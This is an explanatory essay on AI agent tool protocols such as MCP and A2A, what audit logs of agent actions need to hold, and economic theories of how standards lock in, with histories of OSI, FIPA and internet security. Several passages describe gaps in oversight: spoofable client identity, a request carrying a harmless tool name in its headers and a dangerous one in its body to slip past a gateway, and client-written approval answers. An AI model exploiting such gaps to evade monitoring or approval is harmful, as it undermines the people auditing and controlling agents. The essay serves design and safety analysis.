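# When AI Agent Interfaces, Tool-Use Protocols and Logging Formats Become Standards

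## Agent interfaces, protocols and logs, and when they become standards

Agent interface standards are shared technical rules for how AI agents call outside software, hand work to one another and record what they did. An AI agent here is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps by calling tools or other agents. Researchers also use the word more broadly. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, defines an agent as any computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts towards an objective. That definition includes robots and the rule-based programs of the 1990s.

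A language model by itself produces text. It acts on the world when the application around it treats part of that text as a structured request, known as a tool call, and passes it to other software, for instance to search a database or send an email. The application then adds the software's reply to the model's input, and the model continues generating text.

Without shared rules, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and fifty tools would need 500 connectors. If all sixty programs follow the same rules, each needs only one implementation. A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages between systems, and its specification is the document that states those rules. Specifications for internet software usually grade their rules with capitalised words: MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation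 that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The grading matters for safety because a developer with a good reason can skip a rule marked SHOULD and still claim to follow the protocol.

A message can also arrive intact and in the format a protocol requires without anyone having established what the sender meant. Yuan and colleagues give the example "Book a flight to Springfield", which doesn't specify which Springfield.

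A specification becomes a de facto standard when it becomes widely used without approval from a formal standards body. A formal standard has been approved through the published process of a body such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues many of the internet's core specifications, or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Readers can learn from the label who can change the document and by what procedure, but not how good it is or how many people use it. Agent software tends to combine both kinds of standard. The example below is sent over HTTP, the web's message protocol and a formal IETF standard, but follows a tool protocol that spread by adoption. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) in turn relies on OAuth 2.1, a scheme for delegating access that the page cites as an IETF draft.

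### One search, field by field

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant manager's agent that has to arrange an urgent ingredient order. Before ordering, it needs to know what is in the storeroom. Suppose the restaurant's inventory system offers a tool named `search_inventory`. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. In MCP the client is the part of the AI application that sends requests, and the server is the program that offers tools. Under the July 2026 specification the request could look like this:

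```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: inventory.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_inventory

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_inventory",
    "arguments": { "query": "fresh basil" },
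    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "kitchen-manager", "version": "2.3"
      },
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d3b24f6889ab0c4d2e6f1357-5b8d20e4a1c7f936-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The part in braces is JSON, a text format made of named fields. `jsonrpc` identifies the general convention the message uses to ask a remote program to run an operation. `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. `method` gives the kind of operation, here a tool call. `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds its input, in a structure the server has already published.

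The `_meta` block holds information about the request itself. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which are the optional features the client supports. The empty braces mean that the client declares none. `clientInfo`, the name and version of the client software, is optional. So is `traceparent`, an identifier that links this call to the other steps of the same job. The sample search for "otters" in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) leaves out both required fields, presumably to save space, so a server that follows the specification has to reject it.

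The lines above the JSON are HTTP headers, and three of them repeat information from the body. The repetition lets a gateway, a machine between client and server that filters or routes traffic, act on the tool's name without reading the body. It also allows abuse, because a request might have a harmless tool name in the headers for the gateway and a dangerous one in the body for the server. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that reads the body to reject a request whose headers and body don't match.

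### What the log entry would have to hold

Say the search returns the wrong stock figure, the agent orders forty kilos of basil, and the owner wants to know how it happened. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients log tool use for audit, without a list of what to log. Working back from the owner's questions gives something like this:

| Question afterwards | What the entry has to hold | Where the information is |
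|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person or business behind the agent; the agent software and the model it ran | Software name in `clientInfo`, if the client sent it; the rest outside the JSON |
| With what authority? | The permission used, its limits, who granted it and when it expires | The access token, or the records of the system that issued it |
| Did a person approve this call? | Who approved, when, and what they saw on the screen | The client application, if it asked anyone |
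| What did the agent request? | Server address, tool, arguments, and the tool's description at that moment | All in the request except the description, which came in an earlier reply |
| What was the result? | The reply or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, any error, and the times | The reply and the clocks of both machines |
| Which job was it part of? | An identifier that stays the same across every step | `traceparent`, if the client sent it |
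| Has anyone altered the entry? | A signature, or a fingerprint chained to earlier entries | The logging system |

Some of the obvious fields can mislead. The `id` only has to differ from those of the client's other unanswered requests, so 41 can be used again the same afternoon and does not permanently identify one request. In the reply, a `resultType` of `complete` means that the exchange finished, but the same reply can carry `isError: true` because the tool failed. A log that kept only `resultType` would make a failed search look like a success. The entry should refer to the access token without copying it, because whoever holds a token of this type can use it.

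### Tools, other agents and the record

The search uses an agent-to-tool interface, which takes a described input and returns a described output. To order the basil in Jones and Blount's example, the restaurant's agent instead asks a supplier's agent to find it, and the supplier's agent may take several turns and propose a substitute. This exchange uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025 that lets agents find each other and delegate tasks.

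*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts of A2A. An Agent Card lists what an agent can do and what credentials it requires. Agents communicate through messages. A task is a unit of work with a state, such as submitted, working or completed, and it can pause for more input or for a human's authorisation. Artifacts are the outputs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, the requesting side receives a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through. It cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. As Jones and Blount point out, the distinction between the two protocols depends on the interaction, and one system may offer both interfaces.

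The log is a third interface. Auditors, security staff and monitoring programs depend on its field names just as a server depends on `arguments`. The log also has to cover the other two interfaces. If the supplier's agent consults its own price list before it answers, the restaurant's log will show a task that went from working to completed, and the price lookup will appear in the supplier's log. Nobody can match the entries unless both companies recorded a common identifier and are willing to share their logs.

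### Five safety properties

A safety property of an interface is a feature that lets people limit, stop, attribute or reconstruct what an agent does. Five of these properties are directly relevant to the basil search.

Identity means knowing which agent sent a request and for whom it acts. The only identifying information in the message is `clientInfo`, and MCP's overview page warns developers not to rely on it for security decisions, because the sender fills it in and the protocol does not verify it. Any program can call itself `kitchen-manager`. The JSON also does not mention the restaurant's manager, for whom the agent acts.

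Authorisation is proof that the agent has permission to act. The message does carry this proof, as a token in the `Authorization` header. An authorisation server issues the token, a string, typically after the account's owner has agreed to a set of permissions called scopes. Under MCP's authorisation rules, the inventory server must check that the token is meant for it and refuse one that is invalid or expired, but authorisation is optional in MCP. A scope for reading inventory also covers every search the agent might run, so it doesn't show that the owner approved this particular one.

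Human approval is a person's agreement to a particular action. It differs from authorisation mainly in timing. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth captures consent once, when access is granted, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. The example message has no field for approval. MCP's page on tools recommends (as a SHOULD) but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. A server can request confirmation by replying `input_required` with a question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. But the client program writes that answer, so "accept" is weak evidence that a person chose it. In this example the server cannot ask, because the client declared no capabilities.

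Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. The message has nothing for this either, and perhaps it should not, since that decision belongs to the owner, not the agent. The client must send the token with every request, which gives the server a chance to check the permission each time. Whether the server detects in time that the owner has withdrawn consent depends on how it validates tokens. A client can cancel a single request by closing the response stream, but this leaves the permission intact.

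The last property is a reliable record, one complete enough for someone to answer the questions in the table and hard to alter unnoticed. `traceparent` helps link the steps. The request has no field that would expose later tampering, and no field can make either side keep a log.

### What becomes expensive to change

The maintainers of MCP could fill the gap on approval with a new field, `approvedBy`. Making it optional would cause little disruption, because servers that did not support the field could ignore it. But an investigator would learn almost nothing from its absence, since nobody may have approved the call, or the client may be older than the field. Making the field compulsory would give its absence a meaning, but would break every client that nobody had updated.

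MCP already contains a mild case of this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a `resultType` field in replies from July 2026, but clients must treat a reply from an older server that lacks the field as `complete`. That is harmless for a status field, but the same rule applied to `approvedBy` would treat a missing field as approval.

Changes to the basic form of a request take more work. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes what happens when programs from before and after the July 2026 revision are used together. An old client fails with a server that supports only the new version, and it can't upgrade itself. A new client fails with an old server, which may process the request under the old rules instead of rejecting it. The pairs work if one side supports both versions, but then somebody has to write, test and secure two sets of behaviour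 for as long as the old programs remain in use.

It is hard to say how many programs that would affect. The July announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the project's main software kits, but this is a poor guide to the number of separate programs because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The existing users and software that depend on a standard are its installed base, and each of them has to do work before a change takes full effect. If switching is more trouble than a better alternative is worth to them, they stay, which economists call lock-in. Change is difficult but still possible, and the maintainers did make breaking changes in July 2026. Logs are harder to correct than software, because a developer can update a client later but nobody can add an approval to last year's log if no one recorded it at the time.

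The people who write these specifications therefore have to decide when to settle the fields for identity, authorisation, approval, revocation and records. If they do it while agents are new, they may make their own mistakes part of the standard. Waiting will let them see which fields matter in practice, but by then more systems will be in use and the change will be harder to make.

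## How economists explain the settling of standards

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between settling on a design early or late, in products as different as airliners, cement and typewriters. They largely agree on why many designs give way to one and why users then stay with it, but not on how often users end up with a worse design than they could have had.

### From many designs to one

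William Abernathy and James Utterback described the usual sequence in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978). When a product is new, makers try very different versions, and buyers do not yet know which features they want. Factories rely on general-purpose machines and skilled workers because the product keeps changing. Eventually one version, called the dominant design, wins most of the market, and makers and users come to treat it as normal. Firms then compete mainly on price and reliability. They buy specialised machinery, which lowers the cost of each unit but makes later changes to the product more expensive.

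Ford's Model T played this role in cars and the Douglas DC-3 in airliners. The DC-3, which entered service in 1936, combined features that earlier aircraft had proved, and the result was cheap to fly. Other aircraft of its day were larger, faster or had a longer range.

Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, looked for the same pattern in the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). In their account, a technical breakthrough starts a period of rivalry between designs, which they call an era of ferment. The rivalry ends when one design becomes dominant, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They counted a design as dominant if it took more than half of new sales or installations and stayed above half for at least four years.

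Where patents were not an important factor, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The original version of the breakthrough never became the dominant design, and the winning designs performed worse than the best technology available at the time. Rivalry lasted longer when the breakthrough made firms' existing skills obsolete. In all three industries, sales peaked only after a dominant design emerged.

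The finding on sales supports early work on the safety of agent interfaces, since adoption may peak after the design has settled. The lag in performance is also a concern, because the interface that wins may not have the best authorisation or logging that engineers know how to build.

A dominant design is hard to recognise while it is forming, and the four-year test can identify one only in retrospect. MCP came out in November 2024, so it could not pass that test before late 2028. The comparison with cement is also limited, because programs that exchange messages gain a great deal from sharing a format, while a cement works gains little when another works buys the same kiln.

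### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when a technology becomes more attractive with each person who adopts it. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, came out in 1989.

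His simplest example is an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first drivers choose haphazardly. Once one side is far enough ahead, joining it is safer, and soon everyone does. The side that wins need not be the better one. The drivers had no initial preference for either side that an observer could have used to predict the outcome.

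The formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally large groups of adopters. Members of group R prefer A, and members of group S prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order. Each takes the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. The payoff is a fixed preference plus r for every earlier adopter:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Member of R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
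| Member of S | $a_S + r\,n_A$ | $b_S + r\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already chosen each technology. (Arthur allows r to differ between the groups, but one value keeps the arithmetic short.) A member of R abandons A when B's payoff is higher, which happens when

$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group values its favourite 2 points above the alternative and that r is 0.1. A member of R then switches to B once B leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20, and a member of S switches to A once A leads by more than 20. While the lead is 20 or less, everyone follows their own taste (assuming they also do so when both options are worth the same to them), and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once the lead reaches 21, every new arrival picks the leader, so the lead can only grow.

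With equal groups, it takes 21² = 441 adopters on average for one side to get 21 ahead, but contests vary widely. About half would end within 335 adopters, and one in ten would still be undecided after 900. The strength of the effect matters even more. If r falls to 0.05, one side has to get 41 ahead, and the average contest lasts 1,681 adopters.

Small interventions can greatly change the odds before either standard has won. A sponsor who signs up ten adopters for A before anyone else arrives raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. Once A has won and leads a newcomer by 1,000 adopters, that lead makes A worth 100 points more to the next adopter. The newcomer therefore needs an intrinsic advantage of more than 100 points to attract that adopter. This threshold is fifty times the difference in taste that initially divided the groups. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not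 estimates for any agent protocol.

Arthur concluded that governments would struggle to correct the outcome with subsidies. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the excluded technology has no effect, and one large enough to work may drive out the leader instead of restoring a balance.

The model leaves out adopters' ability to wait and their expectations about what later adopters will choose. Nobody owns either technology in the model, so no owner can cut prices to help one catch up. The model also has no limit on the gain from each extra adopter, and Arthur accepts that both technologies may survive if that gain runs out.

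For safety, the example's most important limitation is that it covers only a newcomer that has to displace the leader. The maintainers of a leading protocol can add a safety feature to it and keep its users, so they do not face the 100-point hurdle. Their problem is getting the feature to existing users. In Arthur's model, later adopters get improved variants of a technology but earlier adopters keep the variant they chose, much as an MCP client that nobody updates keeps following the old rules.

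### Buying what others will buy

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) includes the future adopters whom Arthur left out. It studies network effects, which make a product more useful to each buyer as more people use it. *Network Externalities* (Page and Lopatka, 1997) separates direct effects in physical networks from indirect effects in virtual ones. A telephone has a direct effect because each new subscriber is someone else to call. A computer's effect is mostly indirect, since more owners give programmers a reason to write software for it. MCP resembles the computer, because one restaurant's client gains nothing from talking to another's, but more clients give suppliers of inventory software a reason to offer a server.

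In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers estimate how large each network will become before they buy. Firms take these expectations as given when they decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations prove correct. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one firm's network to be large, they pay more for its product, the firm sells more, and the network becomes large. If they had expected a rival's network to be large, that network could have grown instead. A reputation for winning therefore helps a firm even if its product is ordinary, and the backing of a well-known AI company may persuade developers to adopt a protocol before they have read its rules on authorisation.

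The same model shows why firms disagree over compatibility. A firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose it, because its rivals would then share that advantage, and may do so even when buyers would gain more than compatibility costs. Firms with small networks tend to want compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

### Staying too long and moving too fast

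In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry can stay with an old standard when every firm would rather leave it. They found that it cannot if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. The first firm switches because it knows that the second will follow, and the second knows the same about the third. But when firms are unsure what the others want, they may all wait for another to go first, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

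Suppose two firms are deciding whether to switch to a new standard, with invented payoffs. Each earns 5 if both keep the old standard, 8 if both switch, and 2 if it switches alone. A firm that thinks the other will follow with probability p can expect to earn 8p + 2(1 − p) by switching first, which exceeds 5 only if p is above one half. If each firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will follow, both keep the old standard, even though both would earn more if they switched together.

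Firms can solve this problem by talking to each other if they turn out to agree. If they don't, talking can increase inertia, because a firm that prefers the old standard can announce that it will not switch. Farrell and Klemperer's later survey, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), lists waiting to see what others do as one way coordination can break down, along with mistakes and a split into rival camps.

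*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) changes the setting to one where users arrive over time and an installed base already depends on the old standard. Because the changeover is gradual, the first users of the new standard bear most of the burden of incompatibility. They have no reason to count the benefit to later users, so they may refuse a standard that would be better for everyone in the long run. This inertia can occur even when everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

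The opposite error, excess momentum, can also affect an installed base. New users may rush to a standard that benefits them immediately and ignore the people they strand on the old one. Academia Sinica's *Notes Installed Base and Compatibility* (2016) give the example of home-movie film. After Super 8mm came out, owners of standard 8mm equipment found it harder to buy related products, a harm that the makers of Super 8mm did not take into account. Which error occurs depends largely on how soon the new standard benefits its first users.

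Firms can exploit both effects. A firm that announces a product early can persuade buyers to wait for it, which slows the growth of the old product's user base. A temporary price cut on an existing product can keep a rival out permanently. Farrell and Saloner found that such moves could help or harm users overall.

The maintainers of an agent protocol could change it too slowly or too quickly. They may be slow because the first company to demand proof of human approval with each tool call will turn away clients that cannot supply it, and may lose business to a less demanding competitor. A hasty revision may leave owners running outdated software that no longer gets security fixes.

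### Committees and converters

Negotiation might help firms that stay put because they are unsure what the others will do. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where two firms negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice, with a market, where one firm commits itself and the other follows. In the model, each firm prefers its own standard but would rather accept its rival's than have none in common. Both firms in the market may commit at the same moment and end up incompatible, while the committee takes longer because each firm holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

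The committee is more likely to produce a common standard, and it performs better overall even after Farrell and Saloner count the value of speed. They also examined a hybrid in which firms negotiate but may still commit on their own. The hybrid performed better than the pure committee, presumably because a firm that commits ends the stalemate.

This result about reaching agreement does not show that the standard will be good. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) added quality to the problem. They assumed that each sponsor knows how good its own proposal is while the others do not, and that sponsors neither compromise on substance nor pay one another to concede. A sponsor with a better proposal then has more reason to hold out, so delay helps select the better one. The harm from delay may still outweigh the benefit of a better standard, and sometimes the committee would do better to choose at random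 immediately. A neutral outsider with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both waiting and random choice, even without knowing which proposal is better. Both models include only the benefits and harms to participants, leaving out effects on others, such as a customer whose records an agent deletes by mistake.

Converters let people communicate without agreeing on a standard. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992), Farrell and Saloner found that converters can leave users worse off. This result assumes that the converter is imperfect and that its buyers ignore the harm their choice does to everyone else.

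Suppose that 100 people use system A and that each gains 0.1 points for every user on the network, or 10 points in total. Twenty of them prefer system B by 2 points. Without a converter they stay on A, because a network of twenty on B would give each of them only 2 + 2 = 4 points. Then a two-way converter that preserves 90% of the value of a connection between the systems goes on sale for 0.5 points. Each of the twenty can now get 2 + 2 + 7.2 − 0.5 = 10.7 points on B, so they all switch and gain 14 points in total. The eighty who stay on A each lose a tenth of the value of their connections to the twenty, which is 0.2 points each and 16 in total. The group has lost 2 points overall and no longer has a common standard.

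Farrell and Saloner also showed that a firm in sole control of one of the systems may have reason to make conversion costly. For agent interfaces, the information lost in conversion may be the more serious problem. If one protocol has a field for the person who approved a purchase and the other does not, the converter has nowhere to put the name. A language model translating between the two formats would have the same problem.

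### The dispute over the keyboard

Much of the debate over whether lock-in does harm has been about typewriters. Christopher Sholes settled on the QWERTY layout in 1873 because it made his machine's type bars jam less often. Remington manufactured the machine, typists learned the layout, and employers bought machines that typists could already use. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David gave three reasons why the layout lasted after jamming no longer mattered. Typists' skills and the machines depended on each other, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily retrain.

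David also claimed that the market had settled on the wrong layout. August Dvorak had designed an alternative in the 1930s, and Arthur repeated a report that it was 35% faster. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that typists' higher output would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. If those figures were right, employers had passed up a large return for decades.

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence and found that the Navy trials were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a later study, done for the US General Services Administration in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. With further training, they then improved less than typists who trained on QWERTY. Other research put the advantage of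 Dvorak's layout at a few per cent. QWERTY had also beaten a number of rival keyboards in the early years, when typing contests were popular and people had a good chance of noticing a much faster layout.

Path dependence means that earlier choices limit later ones. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) separated three claims that people often call path dependence.

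First-degree path dependence is a lasting choice that does no harm, as in Arthur's example of clocks. The hands of Florence's 1433 cathedral clock ran anticlockwise. Clockmakers abandoned that convention after about 1550, and nobody is worse off for the change.

Second-degree path dependence occurs when people make a choice that is reasonable given what they know but later regret it. Arthur mentions the narrow gauge of British railways, which engineers chose for sound reasons before traffic outgrew it. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. This made it hard for any single line to change.

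Third-degree path dependence is a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct at a net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this degree implies market failure, and that writers often support claims of it with evidence for the weaker degrees.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply the test to an example from Arthur's 1989 article. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, and so chooses A, although B would be worth more if many people adopted it. If adopters know this and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is bad luck. The error is avoidable only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from knowing it. Liebowitz and Margolis picture two towns that become more productive as more firms move in. With 100 firms expected, the landowner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 to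 attract the early arrivals, while the landowner in the other could spend up to 1,450. The better town should therefore win, and they extend the argument to owners of patented or copyrighted technologies.

Videotape is the main historical case. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS beat Sony's Betamax because buyers wanted longer recordings. In their account, Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When VHS arrived in the summer of 1977, it could record for four hours and Betamax for two, though the formats were otherwise very similar. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, just under the $1,000 that RCA charged for VHS, but VHS still outsold Betamax within months. Many people believe instead that VHS was the inferior format, and both IIASA and the explanatory page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* repeat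 that story as fact.

This criticism weakens David's example more than his mechanism. Shared skills and equipment can keep a layout in use after its original purpose has gone. But the evidence does not show that QWERTY is a costly mistake, so it is not proof that markets get stuck with bad standards.

But Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism also depends on conditions that agent interfaces may not meet. Their remedy requires an owner of the standard who can recover from later users what it spent on earlier ones, which is difficult with an open protocol that anyone may implement for free. Buyers of video recorders could also see which machine would record a whole film, whereas a company that installs an agent may not discover that its logs are inadequate until after an accident. Some of the losses will then fall on people who had no say in the purchase. These are reasons to think that avoidable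 lock-in is more likely for safety properties than for keyboards, but not evidence that it has happened.

The three degrees also help to sort mistakes in a specification. Leaving out a record of approval is a second-degree mistake if nobody has yet thought of including one, and a third-degree mistake if the designers know that investigators need it and could add it at a reasonable cost.

### Two ways to state the timing problem

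David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described the problem of controlling technology as a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify controls or choose the right ones. By the time they understand the harms, other products and habits depend on the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and engine makers had come to rely on.

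Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour choices they could easily reverse and to look for errors early, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, he accepted that second-degree mistakes would happen and wanted to keep them easy to correct. This is a reason to put a version number in every protocol message and to leave room for new fields.

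David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the internet, used an image of two elephants to describe when to write a standard. On a graph of activity over time, the first elephant is the burst of research that follows a discovery, and the second is the investment that comes when companies start building products. Standards belong in the dip between them. People who write a standard too early do not yet understand the subject. If they wait too long, companies will have invested in incompatible designs and will ignore the standard. Andrew Tanenbaum, whose textbook *Computer Networks* made the image well known, used it to explain the failure of OSI, a set of network protocols from formal standards bodies.

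Clark's account is the more hopeful of the two because it includes a good time to write a standard. That time exists only if research slows before investment takes off. When companies are in a hurry, investment follows closely behind research, and the people writing the standard may have too little time to finish it.

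## What earlier computing standards show about acting too early or too late

OSI, Tanenbaum's example of bad timing, was early because its designers wrote the specifications before anyone had software to test them with, and late because a rival already had users by the time they finished. Engineers also added most of the internet's security features late, to protocols that many people already depended on. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) draw on both histories to judge what may happen to agent protocols.

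### OSI against TCP/IP

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a US Defense Department network for research computers that began operating in late 1969. Its first protocol for communication between computers, NCP, assumed a single uniform network. In the early 1970s the department's research agency was also building radio and satellite networks, which had different packet sizes, delays and faults that NCP could not handle. Two protocols published in September 1981 solved this problem. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses and routes packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes delivery reliable. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET's operators turned NCP off, and every machine on the network had to use TCP/IP.

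Engineers call this kind of changeover a flag day. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compares case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body. It notes that a flag day was still manageable then because the network had so few machines.

OSI was the main competitor to TCP/IP in the 1980s. ISO and the CCITT, an international committee for telegraph and telephone standards, developed it with support from the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC. National delegations spent years negotiating a complete set of specifications and settled the details too soon, before anyone had tried them in working software. They also made the specifications very complex to reconcile competing interests. Programmers then had trouble writing implementations that worked together. The IETF, by contrast, wanted a working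 implementation with each proposal, an approach that Clark summed up in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

By the early 1990s, many of the committees working on OSI were arranging meetings and exchanging drafts by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made TCP/IP effectively impossible to displace, and the United States and the European Union stopped trying to make people use OSI. A few parts of OSI survived, including X.509, the format of the certificates that identify secure websites.

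Timing explains only part of OSI's failure. TCP/IP had a head start in universities, and its software was free. The Defense Department's research agency paid for an implementation in BSD, a version of the Unix operating system with open code, and many others adopted it. Thaler and Aboba think this ultimately made the difference. They also describe Novell's protocol IPX, which arguably had a better initial design than IP but still lost. No international committee had delayed IPX, but its code and specification were closed. So even a well-timed OSI would have had to compete with free software that people were already using. OSI was also hard to implement, and government backing did not save it.

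### Agent languages before capable agents

In the 1990s, researchers designed languages for software agents to communicate with one another. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme early in the decade. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group that companies and universities set up in 1996, later published its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL.

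Both languages label each message with the kind of act it performs, such as `inform` or `request`. A message can also name an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines the terms in its content. If the restaurant's agent had used FIPA-ACL to order basil, it would have sent a `request`, and the supplier's agent would have needed the same definitions of herbs, quantities and delivery times.

FIPA went further and defined each act by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may send `inform` only if it believes the statement and does not think the recipient already has a view on whether it is true. This describes reasonably well how people inform each other, but it is a poor protocol rule because a receiving program cannot check what another company's program believes.

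FIPA therefore fixed the meaning of messages before companies had agents worth connecting. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) report that the standards never reached the scale of the open web, mainly because agents of that period lacked the general reasoning ability to support applications that would have justified adopting a complicated standard. They also describe how the effort of agreeing on ontologies and labelling data held back the Semantic Web, a project of the early 2000s to make the meaning of web pages readable by machines. FIPA's agents needed shared vocabularies too, so they probably required some of the same effort.

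Waiting a few years would not have saved these languages. In Petrova and colleagues' publication counts, which are reliable only from 2002, the share of computer science papers that mention FIPA-ACL or agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000. Investment did not follow the research, and language models that could interpret loosely worded requests came roughly two decades later. The lack of such models is a plausible explanation for the languages' failure, but we cannot tell from a historical survey whether a simpler standard would have spread among the weaker agents of the time.

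MCP relies on the model to interpret most of the meaning from ordinary-language descriptions of each tool. Developers no longer have to agree on an ontology first, but the model may misinterpret a request, as with the flight to Springfield. FIPA's failure is only a limited warning about standardizing safety properties, because two companies can agree on a field for the person who approved an order without agreeing on what their agents believe.

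### Four late repairs

The internet's early designers had reasons to neglect security. Their users were a small group of academics who largely trusted one another, and home access seemed implausible. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, around a tenth of those connected. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin published an analysis of flaws in TCP/IP. The protocols had no way to verify a sender's address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine and run commands on another. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, neglecting security was a second-degree mistake, a reasonable choice that people later regretted.

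Engineers wrote specifications for better protocols, some of them within a few years. Bucknall and colleagues follow four of these, and adoption was slow in every case:

| Protocol | What it adds | Year of specification | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic and a check on the site's identity | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017; now widespread |
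| IPv6 | A much larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in October 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on the records that turn domain names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% in October 2026 |
| RPKI | Signed statements of which network may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | Reached 50% coverage only recently |

The IPv6 figure comes from Google's running count of its own visitors, and the DNSSEC figure comes from a public tracker. Of the two, only the IPv6 figure is a share of users, so the table cannot be used to rank the four by difficulty. IPv6 also differs from the other three in that its main purpose is to supply addresses, which makes it better evidence about replacing a basic protocol than about adding security to one.

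Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. An obstacle is practical when a secure protocol exists but installation costs, extra computing time or the risk of disrupting a service deter people from adopting it. It is economic when people could install the protocol fairly easily but have too little reason to. Collective-action problems are economic because each party gains little unless the others also act.

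DNSSEC faces a collective-action problem because it works only if domain owners sign their records and the operators of resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, check the signatures. Suppose signing costs an owner $10 a year and would prevent $40 of harm if every resolver checked. If only a tenth of them check, signing prevents $4 of harm and is not worth the cost. Resolver operators then have little reason to start checking, because few records are signed. Removing a practical obstacle can ease this economic one. If a tool cut the cost of signing to $3, signing would be worthwhile even with only a tenth of resolvers checking.

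RPKI has a similar problem, because it protects an address holder only when other networks check what the holder has signed. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a network can claim addresses that belong to someone else. With RPKI, the rightful holder signs a statement that other networks can check to detect the false claim.

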